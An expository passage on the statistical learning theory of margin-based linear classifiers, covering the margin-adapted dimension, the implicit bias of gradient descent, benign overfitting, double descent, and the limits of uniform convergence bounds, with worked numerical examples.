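Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2012), in *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning*, combine the dimension and the margin in a single number. Their *margin-adapted dimension* $k_\gamma$ is the smallest $k$ such that, after we remove some $k$ directions from the inputs, the average squared length of what remains is at most $\gamma^2k$. If $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix $\mathbb E[xx^\top]$, which are the average squared lengths along its principal directions, then

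$$k_\gamma=\min\Big\{k:\ \sum_{i=k+1}^d\lambda_i\le\gamma^2k\Big\}.$$

This is never much larger than either $d$ or the norm-based figure $\mathbb E\|x\|^2/\gamma^2$, and it can be far smaller than both.

The theorem is about *margin-error minimisation*. Any algorithm of this type returns a $w$ of length at most 1 that leaves as few training examples as possible with a margin of $\gamma$ or less. Let $n_\varepsilon$ be the sample size at which every such algorithm has, with high probability, an error at most $\varepsilon$ above the best achievable margin loss. Up to constants and logarithms,

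$$k_\gamma\ \le\ n_\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{k_\gamma}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The upper bound holds for every distribution. The lower bound requires features that are independent, possibly after a rotation, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. It also requires $\varepsilon$ small enough that the target error is below 1/2. Since the two bounds differ by a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$, they determine the sample size well for moderate errors but not for very small ones.

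### Ten large directions and 100,000 small ones

Suppose the inputs have mean zero, with ten directions of variance 100 each and 100,000 further directions with equal variances that add up to 1. The dimension is 100,010 and the average squared length is 1,001. At $\gamma=0.4$ the norm-based figure is $1{,}001/0.16$, or about 6,256. The margin-adapted dimension is 10, because removing the ten large directions leaves an average squared length of 1, which is below $0.16\times10=1.6$, while removing only nine leaves 101, which is above $0.16\times9=1.44$.

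| Margin $\gamma$ | Norm-based figure | Margin-adapted dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6,256 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100,100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 9,092 |
| 0.001 | 1 billion | 90,919 |

Even for the same inputs, which row applies depends on the labels. If the features are Gaussian and the label is the sign of the coordinate along one of the large directions, scores typically have size 10, and only 3% of points lie within 0.4 of the boundary. The learner can then use $\gamma=0.4$ even though there is no empty gap between the classes. If the label is instead the sign of the coordinate along one of the small directions, scores typically have size 0.003. Even $\gamma=0.001$ then leaves a quarter of the points inside the margin, and the margin-adapted dimension is almost the full dimension.

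### Why the two measures can be added

*Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning* (Sabato, Srebro and Tishby, 2010), an earlier version of this work, proves the upper bound by extending the averaging argument for fat-shattering. Suppose halfspaces shatter $m$ points with margin $\gamma$, and let $B^2$ be the average squared length of the points after we remove $k$ directions. A convexity argument lets us assume that, for every labelling $y$, some $w$ of length at most 1 gives the points scores of exactly $\gamma y_1,\dots,\gamma y_m$.

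The $k$ removed directions can contribute only score vectors in a subspace of dimension at most $k$. Project the $m$ scores onto the complement of that subspace, which has at least $m-k$ dimensions. The remaining scores must come entirely from the short parts of the inputs. Averaging over random labels, as before, gives

$$\gamma(m-k)\le B\sqrt m .$$

When $k=0$, this reduces to the earlier bound $m\le(B/\gamma)^2$, and when $B=0$, it reduces to the dimension bound $m\le k$. In the example, $k=10$, $B=1$ and $\gamma=0.4$ give $m\le21$, so halfspaces can shatter at most 21 such points with this margin. Without a margin, they can shatter 100,010.

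For the lower bound, Sabato and colleagues show that if halfspaces are likely to shatter a random sample of $m$ points with margin $\gamma$, then $m/2$ examples are too few to guarantee a low error. Split the sample into two halves. Some $w$ labels the first half correctly and the second half entirely wrongly, both with margin $\gamma$, and $-w$ does the reverse. At least one of the two is wrong on any new point, so one of them has an error of at least 1/2 even though it fits one of the halves perfectly. A learner that chooses among the halfspaces that fit its examples could therefore do no better than guessing. When the features are independent and light-tailed, the sample is likely to be shattered if $m$ is a small enough multiple of $k_\gamma$.

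### Easier problems with the same spectrum or a large one

The argument allows margin-error minimisation to make an unlucky choice, so it does not limit what a better algorithm could do. Sabato and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian classes. Suppose there are a million dimensions, the variance is 1 in every direction, and the class centres are at $+10$ and $-10$ on one axis. At $\gamma=5$, almost no point lies inside the margin and $k_\gamma$ is 38,462, so margin-error minimisation needs a number of examples of that order.

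Averaging $y_ix_i$ over just 400 examples gives a vector with length 10 along the useful axis and about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000/400}=50$ in all other directions together. A new point's score, multiplied by its label, then has mean 100 and standard deviation 51, so the error is about 2.5%. The training points are nearly orthogonal and equally long, so the max-margin classifier gives them nearly equal weights and would do about as well. Its margin on the sample is about 51, but a rule that accepts any halfspace with a margin of 5 could return a different classifier.

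The eigenvalues also do not determine the sample size when the features are dependent. Suppose the label is the first coordinate, which is $\pm1$. In one distribution, all other coordinates are independently $\pm1/\sqrt2$. In the other, they are either all zero or all independently $\pm1$, each with probability 1/2. Both distributions have the same covariance matrix and, at $\gamma=1$, a margin-adapted dimension of about $d/3$. Sabato and colleagues prove that the first requires a number of examples proportional to $d$. For the second, one example whose other coordinates are all zero is enough, because only one $w$ of length 1 gives it a margin of 1. Ten examples include at least one like this 99.9% of the time.

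### What the data must be like

For a learning rule that only requires a margin, a small sample is enough if the variance outside a few directions is small compared with $\gamma^2$ and the labels depend mainly on those directions. In the example with two Gaussian classes, a better rule can learn from a small sample without the first condition if the class centres are far enough apart. The word-list example needs neither condition, but it requires knowing in advance what kind of classifier to look for. None of these calculations explains why a classifier that fits noisy labels exactly might still predict well.

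Estimating $\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ partly shows whether a real dataset meets the first condition, and Sabato and colleagues point out that this requires only unlabelled examples. But a small sample can give a misleading estimate, because the matrix estimated from $n$ examples has at most $n$ non-zero eigenvalues. With 5,000 emails and 100,000 words, the estimated margin-adapted dimension cannot exceed 5,000, whatever the true value is. Checking the labels is harder. For text, Joachims's results with low-ranked words are a reason not to assume that a few high-variance directions determine the topic.

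## Classifiers that fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well

A halfspace with more dimensions than examples can usually fit every training label, even if a few are wrong. For some data distributions, mathematicians have proved that one particular rule that fits noisy data exactly predicts almost as well as the best possible rule. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) called this *benign overfitting*. Textbooks had long described such an exact fit, or *interpolation*, as a sign that a model will predict badly. Infinitely many weight vectors fit the sample, and some of them are useless on new data, so the proofs analyse the one that training selects.

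### Which perfect fit gradient descent selects

As shown earlier, gradient descent on the squared loss, starting at $w=0$, finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. Classifiers are more often trained on the *logistic loss*, $\ln(1+e^{-t})$ with $t=y(w\cdot x)$. If $w$ separates the training data, doubling it lowers this loss on every example, so no finite $w$ minimises the loss and the weights grow without limit. But predictions depend only on the direction of $w$, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier. This holds for any separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small step size.

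To see why, note that for large $t$ the loss is almost exactly $e^{-t}$. Each step then adds to $w$ a multiple of

$$\sum_i e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i)}\,y_ix_i .$$

Suppose $\|w\|=100$ and two examples lie 0.5 and 0.6 from the boundary. Their factors are $e^{-50}$ and $e^{-60}$, so the closer example has about 22,000 times as much influence. As $w$ grows, the examples closest to the boundary determine almost all of each step, and the direction of $w$ approaches that of a sum of these examples with non-negative weights. This is the optimality condition for the max-margin classifier that appeared in the leave-one-out proof.

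The exponentials also make convergence slow. With a single example at $x=1$ labelled +1, gradient descent in very small steps follows $dw/dt=e^{-w}$, so $w$ grows like $\ln t$. In general, $w$ equals $u\ln t$ plus a remainder, where $u$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, and the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, so continuing from a thousand steps to a million only halves the gap.

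This may be why further training can help after the training error reaches zero. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, a drop that could be chance. The held-out loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theory predicts this rise, because longer weight vectors give the remaining mistakes larger scores.

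The choice of optimiser can change the limit. Adam, a popular optimiser that scales each weight's step separately, includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam tends to the usual max-margin direction if this constant is fixed and positive. Without the constant, Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight instead of the Euclidean length. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam had still not reached the usual max-margin direction after two million passes through a small dataset, so the limit may not describe a training run of realistic length. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) recounts a similar result for Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices. The exact version of Muon maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm.

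### How weak directions absorb noise

The theory of benign overfitting began with regression, where the labels are real numbers and the minimum-norm exact fit has an explicit formula. Suppose $y=x\cdot\theta$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of $\mathbb E[xx^\top]$, as before. Bartlett and colleagues define two *effective ranks* for the directions that remain after we remove the $k$ strongest:

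$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the $m$ remaining directions have equal variances, both ranks equal $m$. If one direction has nearly all the remaining variance, both are close to 1.

Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. If $k^*$ is a small enough fraction of $n$, fitting the noise raises the expected squared error on new data, up to constant factors, by

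$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}n+\frac n{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ noisy examples. The second comes from fitting the noise using the weak directions. Suppose there are $m$ weak directions, each with variance $\epsilon$, and $m$ is much larger than $n$. The weak parts of the training inputs are then nearly orthogonal, with squared length about $m\epsilon$. To fit a noise value $s$ on one example, the minimum-norm solution adds $s/(m\epsilon)$ times the weak part of that example to the weights. The weak part of a new input has a dot product of about $\epsilon\sqrt m$ with the weak part of the training example, so the prediction on the new input changes by about $s/\sqrt m$. The noise is independent across the $n$ examples, so the squared changes add up to $\sigma^2n/m$ on average.

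The earlier example had ten directions with variance 100 each and another 100,000 directions whose variances add up to 1. With 1,000 training examples and $b\le100$, $k^*$ is 10 and $R_{k^*}$ is 100,000, so the bracket is $0.01+0.01$. Fitting the noise perfectly therefore raises the prediction error by about 2% of the noise variance, up to constants. The margin-adapted dimension also sets aside the leading directions, but it depends only on the total variance of the others, not on how many directions share it.

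The fit must also preserve the signal, and Bartlett and colleagues prove that it does when $r_0$ is small compared with $n$. With 100,000 equally strong directions and 1,000 examples, the noise would add only 1% of its variance to the prediction error, but the minimum-norm fit would recover on average only 1% of $\theta$. Benign overfitting therefore needs a few strong directions that contain the signal and far more than $n$ weak directions.

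Few infinite sequences of eigenvalues satisfy both requirements. If the covariance stays fixed as $n$ grows and $\lambda_k=k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only for $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$. The requirements are much easier to meet when the dimension is finite but large. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially and we add a little independent noise of equal variance to every coordinate of the inputs, overfitting is benign when the dimension grows faster than $n$ and the total added variance is small compared with $n$, but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the more typical case.

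### Two clusters with some labels flipped

For classification, the max-margin classifier has no explicit formula in general. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, analysed it through gradient descent. Their inputs form two clusters with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a fair coin decides which cluster each example comes from. Around its mean, an input varies independently in each coordinate, possibly after a rotation, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. An adversary may then corrupt a fraction $\eta$ of the labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the max-margin classifier satisfies

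$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)\le\eta+\exp\left(-c\,\frac{\|\mu\|^4}d\right).$$

If the corruption consists of random flips, no classifier can have an error below $\eta$, so the second term bounds the cost of fitting the wrong labels. The theorem requires, for a large constant $C$,

$$d\ge C\max\big\{n\|\mu\|^2,\;n^2\ln(n/\delta)\big\},\qquad \|\mu\|^2\ge C\ln(n/\delta),$$

as well as $\eta\le1/C$ and $n\ge C\ln(1/\delta)$.

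The earlier example with two Gaussian classes shows how one classifier can fit a wrong label and still predict well. The data had a million dimensions, variance 1 in each, cluster centres at distance 10 from the origin, and 400 training examples. Suppose 20 of the labels are flipped and $w$ is the average of $y_ix_i$. The score of a mislabelled training example, multiplied by its wrong label, includes $\|x_i\|^2/400$, or about 2,500, from its own term in the average. The other examples contribute about $-90$, so $w$ easily reproduces the wrong label.

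A new point's score has no such term. Multiplied by the point's correct label, the score has mean 90 and standard deviation 51, which gives an error of about 4%, compared with 2.5% if no labels are flipped. The error is this low even though the angle between $w$ and $\mu$ is about 80°. As before, the max-margin classifier does about as well, because it gives the examples nearly equal weights.

Chatterji and Long prove a version of this last claim by induction over the steps of gradient descent. When $d$ is large enough, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so each example has little effect on the scores of the others. This keeps the losses on any two examples within a constant factor of each other throughout training. A mislabelled example can therefore pull $w$ away from $\mu$ at most a constant times as far as a correctly labelled one pulls it towards $\mu$, so a small enough fraction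 of wrong labels cannot cancel the effect of the correct ones.

Their bound is weaker than the calculation for the average. In the example, $\|\mu\|^4/d$ is 0.01, so the exponential is close to 1 unless $c$ is in the hundreds. The mean score divided by its standard deviation is about $(1-2\eta)\|\mu\|^2\sqrt{n/d}$, which suggests that the true exponent also grows with $n$.

The theorem is more informative when many features each contain a little information. If $s$ features have means $\pm\gamma$ and the rest are irrelevant, then $\|\mu\|^4=\gamma^4s^2$, and for fixed $\gamma$ the error approaches $\eta$ if $s$ grows faster than $\sqrt d$. In a million dimensions, $\sqrt d$ is 1,000, or 0.1% of the features. Jiashun Jin proved in 2009 that learning from a fixed number of examples is impossible when $s$ is only of order $\sqrt d$, even without label noise.

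Chatterji and Long also ran simulations with 100 training examples and between 100 and 3,000 features, each +1 or −1. The first 100 features each matched the correct label 70% of the time, and any others were coin flips. Each label was wrong with probability 5%. The max-margin classifier had zero training error in every run. Its test error first fell and then rose as the number of features increased.

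The initial fall is surprising because all the added features are noise. With only the 100 useful features, the classifier has to distort their weights to fit the wrong labels. Irrelevant features, much like a soft margin, give it another way to fit those labels while adding little error on new data, but too many of them outweigh the useful features in its predictions. The simulation illustrates this mechanism outside the range of the theorem, which for $n=100$ requires at least 46,000 dimensions even if $C=1$.

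*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) extends the theory to halfspaces with an offset. Appending a constant 1 to every input makes the examples less orthogonal, which adds conditions that are strictest when labels are noisy. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the offset does not change the asymptotic threshold for benign overfitting. According to the paper, Hashimoto and colleagues substantially weakened the earlier assumptions in 2025.

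### Exact errors when d and n grow together

These theorems have unspecified constants. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, instead derived the exact limiting error for Gaussian inputs as $n$ and $d$ grow with a fixed ratio $\psi=d/n$. Take the case of variance 1 in every direction, where the label depends, possibly with noise, on the score given by a true unit weight vector. Let $G$ be that score, $Y$ the label and $Z$ an independent standard Gaussian. If a unit vector $w$ has cosine $\rho$ with the true one, $y(w\cdot x)$ on a new point is distributed like $\rho YG+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$. Some $w$ has margin $\kappa$ on the training data if, for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

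$$\mathbb E\Big[\max\big(0,\ \kappa-\rho YG-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z\big)^2\Big]\le\psi(1-\rho^2).$$

The left-hand side measures how far typical points fall short of the margin. The right-hand side measures how much of this shortfall the learner can remove by adjusting $w$ in the remaining directions to fit the sample. The largest possible $\kappa$ is the maximum margin, and the corresponding $\rho$ gives the error, $\Pr[\rho YG+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z\le0]$. For random labels, setting $\kappa=0$ and $\rho=0$ gives $\psi\ge1/2$, which is Cover's threshold $n=2d$.

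On these inputs, once the data are separable, the classifier's error rises towards 1/2 as $d/n$ grows. The margin also grows, because nearly orthogonal points can be separated with a margin of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ whatever their labels. Since the inputs have length about $\sqrt d$, $(R/\gamma)^2$ is then close to $n$. Montanari and colleagues find that the classical margin bound is never below 1 in this setting, even without its constant factor of 4.

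The error curve looks different if the additional dimensions are new features of the same data. Montanari and colleagues also pass the inputs through a layer of random, untrained units before applying the max-margin classifier. As the number of units increases, the error falls steadily and is lowest when there are far more units than examples. In the limit of very many units, the classifier behaves like a soft-margin one on the original inputs, even though it fits every training label. The non-linear part of the features gives each example its own adjustment, like the term of 2,500 in the two-cluster calculation.

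These formulas describe Gaussian features with the same covariances as the real ones. Montanari and colleagues conjectured that the real features have the same limiting error, and their simulations agreed closely. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) later studied this question.

### When classification succeeds and regression fails

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, found that in high enough dimensions every training example becomes a support vector. The max-margin classifier then gives each example a score of exactly $\pm1$, so it is the same as the minimum-norm exact fit to the labels, and squared loss and logistic loss lead to the same classifier. For Gaussian inputs with equal variances, every example is a support vector with probability at least $1-2/n$ once $d>10n\ln n+n-1$, which is about 70,000 dimensions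 for 1,000 examples. The bound based on the fraction of support vectors is then vacuous, even if the classifier predicts well.

To compare the two tasks, suppose the true weight vector has a single non-zero coordinate, scaled so that the correct score has variance 1. Let the *survival* $S$ be the fraction of this weight that the fit recovers, and let the *contamination* $K$ be the standard deviation of what all the other coordinates add to the score. For Gaussian inputs,

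$$\text{squared error}=(1-S)^2+K^2,\qquad \text{classification error}=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac SK .$$

If $S=0.1$ and $K=0.01$, the squared error is 0.81, hardly better than the 1 achieved by always predicting 0, but the classification error is only 3.2%. Regression requires accurate scores, whereas shrinking every score by the same factor leaves all the predicted labels unchanged.

Muthukumar and colleagues calculate when each task succeeds for inputs with a few strong directions and many weak ones. The table covers the case of $n^{3/2}$ dimensions, where $\sqrt n$ strong directions contain the signal and the rest have a variance of about 1. The errors in the table are limits as $n$ grows.

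| Variance of strong directions | Squared error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Grows faster than $n^{1/2}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Grows faster than $n^{1/4}$ but slower than $n^{1/2}$ | 1 | 0 |
| Grows slower than $n^{1/4}$ | 1 | 1/2 |

These errors are measured against the correct labels. Randomly flipping a fixed fraction $\eta<1/2$ of the training labels multiplies the survival by $1-2\eta$, which does not change the limits. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) states that, for a general sequence of variances with the signal in one direction, classification is benign exactly when the contamination is small compared with the surviving signal.

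### Double descent

Experiments on real data show a similar pattern. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, fitted linear models to 10,000 MNIST digits, varying the number of random features from a few to many thousands. When several models fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm. As the number of features grew, the test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model first fitted the training data exactly and predicted no better than chance. With still more features, the error fell below its earlier minimum. They named this curve *double descent*.

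Their explanation is that a larger set of features allows more exact fits, so the smallest norm among them can be lower. In the experiment, the norm peaked together with the test error and then declined. They illustrate this with ten points on a line, for which the scaled norm fell from about 695 with 40 random features to 159 with 4,000. This is consistent with the direction of the norm bounds, though the two exact fits to MNIST discussed earlier are a counterexample.

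Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in networks with one hidden layer. For a network trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, test error peaked near 40,000 weights, one for each combination of example and class. By the same count, fitting ImageNet would take about a billion weights, so they suggested that many ImageNet networks are in the classical regime, before the peak. That estimate seems too high, since the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues fitted nearly all of the random labels assigned to ImageNet images with far fewer weights.

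Error does not always fall a second time. In Montanari and colleagues' curve for equal variances, it keeps rising once the data are separable, and in Chatterji and Long's simulations it eventually rises again. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks require many more dimensions than examples. It studies inputs of fixed dimension, where overfitting can be harmful.

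### Assumptions that the training data do not confirm

All these results assume a known distribution, and a learner with only a training sample cannot easily check whether the data come from that distribution. Benign overfitting in regression requires $R_{k^*}$ to be much larger than $n$, but the value computed from the sample covariance matrix is always at most $n$. The sample covariance matrix limits the estimated margin-adapted dimension in the same way.

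Even the true covariances may not be enough. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent coordinates, an assumption they note fails even for very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models in a suitable feature space. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can give very different results, for instance when training selects the exact fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm.

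The two-cluster example shows that a classifier's fit to its training data can indicate little about how well it predicts. The table gives approximate values for the max-margin classifier with a million dimensions and 400 examples, with error measured against the correct labels.

| Training labels | Training error | Margin | $(R/\gamma)^2$ | Error on new points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 51.0 | 385 | 2.5% |
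| 5% flipped | 0 | 50.8 | 388 | 4% |
| Random | 0 | 50.0 | 400 | 50% |

Someone who knew that the inputs had variance 1 in exactly a million directions could infer from a margin of 50.8 that the labels contain a signal. Without that knowledge, the leave-one-out margin bound is about 96% for the correct labels and 100% for the random ones. A few hundred held-out examples would be enough to distinguish the correct labels from the random ones. Nagarajan and Kolter used a similar distribution to study the limits of uniform convergence.

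## Linear examples in which the margin and norm bounds provably fail

The bounds computed on trained networks could be loose only because of how they were proved. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear problem in which a better uniform convergence proof cannot help. Their classifier predicts almost perfectly, but every two-sided uniform convergence bound for it is close to 1, even if the hypothesis class contains only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on typical samples.

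### Reversing the noise in the training set

Each input has a few signal coordinates and $d$ noise coordinates. The signal part is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance $32/d$, so the noise part $z$ has squared length about 32. The algorithm starts at $w=0$ and takes one gradient step per example to increase $y(w\cdot x)$, which adds $y_ix_i$ to $w$. After $n$ examples, the signal weights are $2nu$ and the noise weights are $\sum_iy_iz_i$.

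For $n=1{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000{,}000$, the table splits a point's score, multiplied by its label, into its sources. The noise in the other examples contributes a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/d}$, or about 1.

| Point | Signal | Its own noise | Noise of other examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | +32 | ±1 | about 36 |
| Same example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | ±1 | about −28 |
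| New point | 4 | none | ±1 | about 4 |

The classifier gets every training example right. It mislabels a new point only if the random part falls below −4, which happens about 4 times in 100,000. But if we replace $z_i$ with $-z_i$ in every training example and keep the signal and label, the classifier gets all 1,000 wrong.

The reversed sample $S'$ has exactly the same distribution as $S$, because a Gaussian vector is as likely to be $-z$ as $z$. It is bad only for the classifier trained on $S$, and a fresh sample has almost no chance of resembling $S'$.

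### Why a smaller class does not help

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem applies even to the most favourable class possible, which contains only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on a collection of samples with total probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound is the largest value of $|\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)|$ over all samples $S$ in the collection and all classifiers $h$ in the class. For $\delta\le1/4$ and large enough $d$, this bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$ for every such collection, although the algorithm's true generalisation gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

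To prove it, draw a random sample $S$ and consider what could go wrong:

- $S$ lies outside the chosen collection, with probability at most $\delta$.
- $S'$ lies outside it, also with probability at most $\delta$, because $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$.
- The classifier trained on $S$ has an error above $\varepsilon$ on new data, with probability at most $\delta$.
- That classifier gets some example in $S'$ right, with probability at most $2\delta/3$.

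These probabilities add up to less than 1, so for some $S$ none of these events occurs. The classifier trained on that $S$ belongs to the class and has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on new data, but its error on $S'$, which belongs to the collection, is 1. Discarding bad samples does not help, because each classifier has its own bad sample and the collection may omit only a fraction $\delta$ of samples across all classifiers.

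With 1,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem's explicit constants require about 13.5 million dimensions. The table shows the same effect at one million dimensions.

The norm bound behaves as the theorem predicts. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and a threshold of $\theta=32$ lies below almost all the training scores. The term $2\|w\|R/(\theta\sqrt n)$ is therefore about 2.1 at every sample size, provided $d/n$ is large. Nagarajan and Kolter also extend the argument to bounds that give each classifier its own value, and to a standard way of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into a guarantee for a single classifier. For the PAC-Bayes case, they prove a lower limit of only about 0.22, which is far above the true error but not vacuous.

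Setting the noise weights to zero would give a classifier with only a few weights, and the VC bound for that classifier is small. The theorem implies that no two-sided uniform convergence argument can extend this bound to the original classifier.

Oddly, the signal in this example weakens as $n$ grows. With a million noise coordinates and 10,000 examples, the error rises to about 11%. Nagarajan and Kolter call this an artefact of their simplifications. If the signal coordinates also varied, the algorithm would have to estimate the boundary, and for large enough $d$ its error would fall with $n$ as usual.

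They found a similar effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Moving each training point to the other sphere and changing its label gives a sample with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in this sample, even with about 65,000 training examples. With radii of 1 and 2, however, it made no errors on new data or the altered sample, so the argument does not apply there.

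### Reversing the signal instead

*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) objects that this failure is in the harmless direction. Uniform convergence fails here because a good classifier does badly on an unlucky sample, which makes it seem less accurate than it is. To guarantee good predictions, we only need to show that bad classifiers rarely do well on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such one-sided bounds, though they know of no easy way to make the existing techniques one-sided.

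Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, extend the result to one-sided bounds. Their data are almost the same. Each input is $y\mu+\xi$, where $\mu$ has length 1 and $\xi$ is a random vector of fixed length perpendicular to $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. The important quantity is

$$\kappa=\frac{n}{d\sigma^2}.$$

Rescaling Nagarajan and Kolter's inputs so that the signal has length 1 gives $\kappa=1/8$.

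Suppose we reverse the signal in every training example but keep the noise and the labels. The result is a typical sample from a different distribution, with $-\mu$ in place of $\mu$. A max-margin classifier trained on this sample learns the wrong signal direction and mislabels almost every new point from the original distribution. But if $\kappa<1$, it relies more on the noise than on the signal, and the noise has not changed. It therefore still labels the whole original sample correctly despite its high error on new points, which is the case that Bartlett and Long said mattered.

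The argument requires a class that contains the algorithm's typical output under both signal directions. Glasgow and colleagues consider this reasonable, because someone designing a bound would not know the signal direction in advance. If the class has to suit only one known distribution, their technique gives the same two-sided result as before.

### A thousand examples in 100,000 dimensions

Suppose $d=100{,}000$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\sigma^2=0.02$, so that $\kappa=1/2$. Let $b$ be the unit vector that separates the training data with the largest margin using noise alone. It points roughly along $\sum_iy_i\xi_i$. In 100,000 dimensions the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, and $b$ gives every training example a margin of about

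$$\sqrt{\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}}=\sqrt2\approx1.41 .$$

The signal direction $\mu$ gives every example a margin of exactly 1. For a mixture $w=\alpha\mu+\beta b$ with $\alpha^2+\beta^2=1$, the margin on the training data is about $\alpha+1.41\beta$. This is largest when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are proportional to the margins of the two directions, which gives $\alpha=0.58$, $\beta=0.82$ and a margin of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$.

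On a new point the signal still contributes $\alpha$, but the noise contributes only a random amount with standard deviation $\beta\sigma$. For the max-margin classifier, $\alpha = 0.577$ and $\beta\sigma = 0.115$. It therefore makes a mistake only when the noise opposes the signal by more than five standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. The table compares this classifier with other mixtures.

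| Signal weight $\alpha$ | Noise weight $\beta$ | Training margin | Error on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (max-margin) | 0.82 | 1.73 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.59 | 7% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 50% |
| −0.20 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 93% |
| −0.58 | 0.82 | 0.58 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

All six classifiers separate the training data. The pure-noise classifier has 82% of the maximum margin but does no better than chance. The perfect classifier has a smaller margin than the one that is wrong 93% of the time.

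This is a heuristic calculation based on the approximations that Glasgow and colleagues use to explain their result. What they prove is much weaker. Their theorem states that, with high probability, every halfspace close enough to the maximum margin has error at most

$$e^{-n/(36d\sigma^4)}+e^{-n/8}.$$

With these numbers the guarantee is about 0.50, no better than guessing. The theorem also requires $d/n$ to exceed an unspecified constant, so it may not apply when $d/n=100$. If $\sigma^2$ were 0.003 and $d$ were 667,000, $\kappa$ would still be 1/2 and the formula would give just under 1%.

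The inputs have squared length $R^2\approx2{,}001$, so the classical margin term $2R/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ is about 1.6 for the max-margin classifier, which is vacuous because it exceeds 1. The tight margin bound is also uninformative, at about 0.94 even if its unknown constant is 1, so the example does not contradict it. The leave-one-out margin bound gives about 67%. It applies only to the max-margin classifier and is not a uniform convergence bound. Avoiding uniform convergence does not help if the bound still depends on $R/\gamma$.

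### Bounds that are powers of 1/margin

Classical margin bounds add a term like $G/\gamma$ or $G/\gamma^2$ to the training error, where $G$ does not depend on the classifier. Glasgow and colleagues prove that when $\kappa<1$ and $d/n$ is large enough, no term of the form $G/\gamma^p$, with $p$ a whole number, can be small for the max-margin classifier.

In the table, the classifier with signal weight −0.58 is the one the SVM returns after we reverse the signal. It has margin 0.58 on the original sample and an error of almost 1, so a valid bound must be at least about 1 at that margin. The maximum margin is three times as large, so a bound proportional to $1/\gamma^p$ is at least about $(1/3)^p$ there, which is 33% for $p = 1$ and 11% for $p = 2$. If the bound must cover every halfspace, the classifier with signal weight −0.20 raises these figures to about 63% and 43%. The true error of the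 maximum-margin classifier is 3 in 10 million.

The margin is still informative when compared with the largest margin on the same sample. Noise alone cannot provide a margin above 1.41, so any halfspace with a larger margin must use the signal in the right direction. By the same approximations, every halfspace with at least 90% of the maximum margin has an error of at most 12%, and every halfspace with at least 99% has an error of at most 0.014%. A power of $1/\gamma$ changes too slowly to match this drop.

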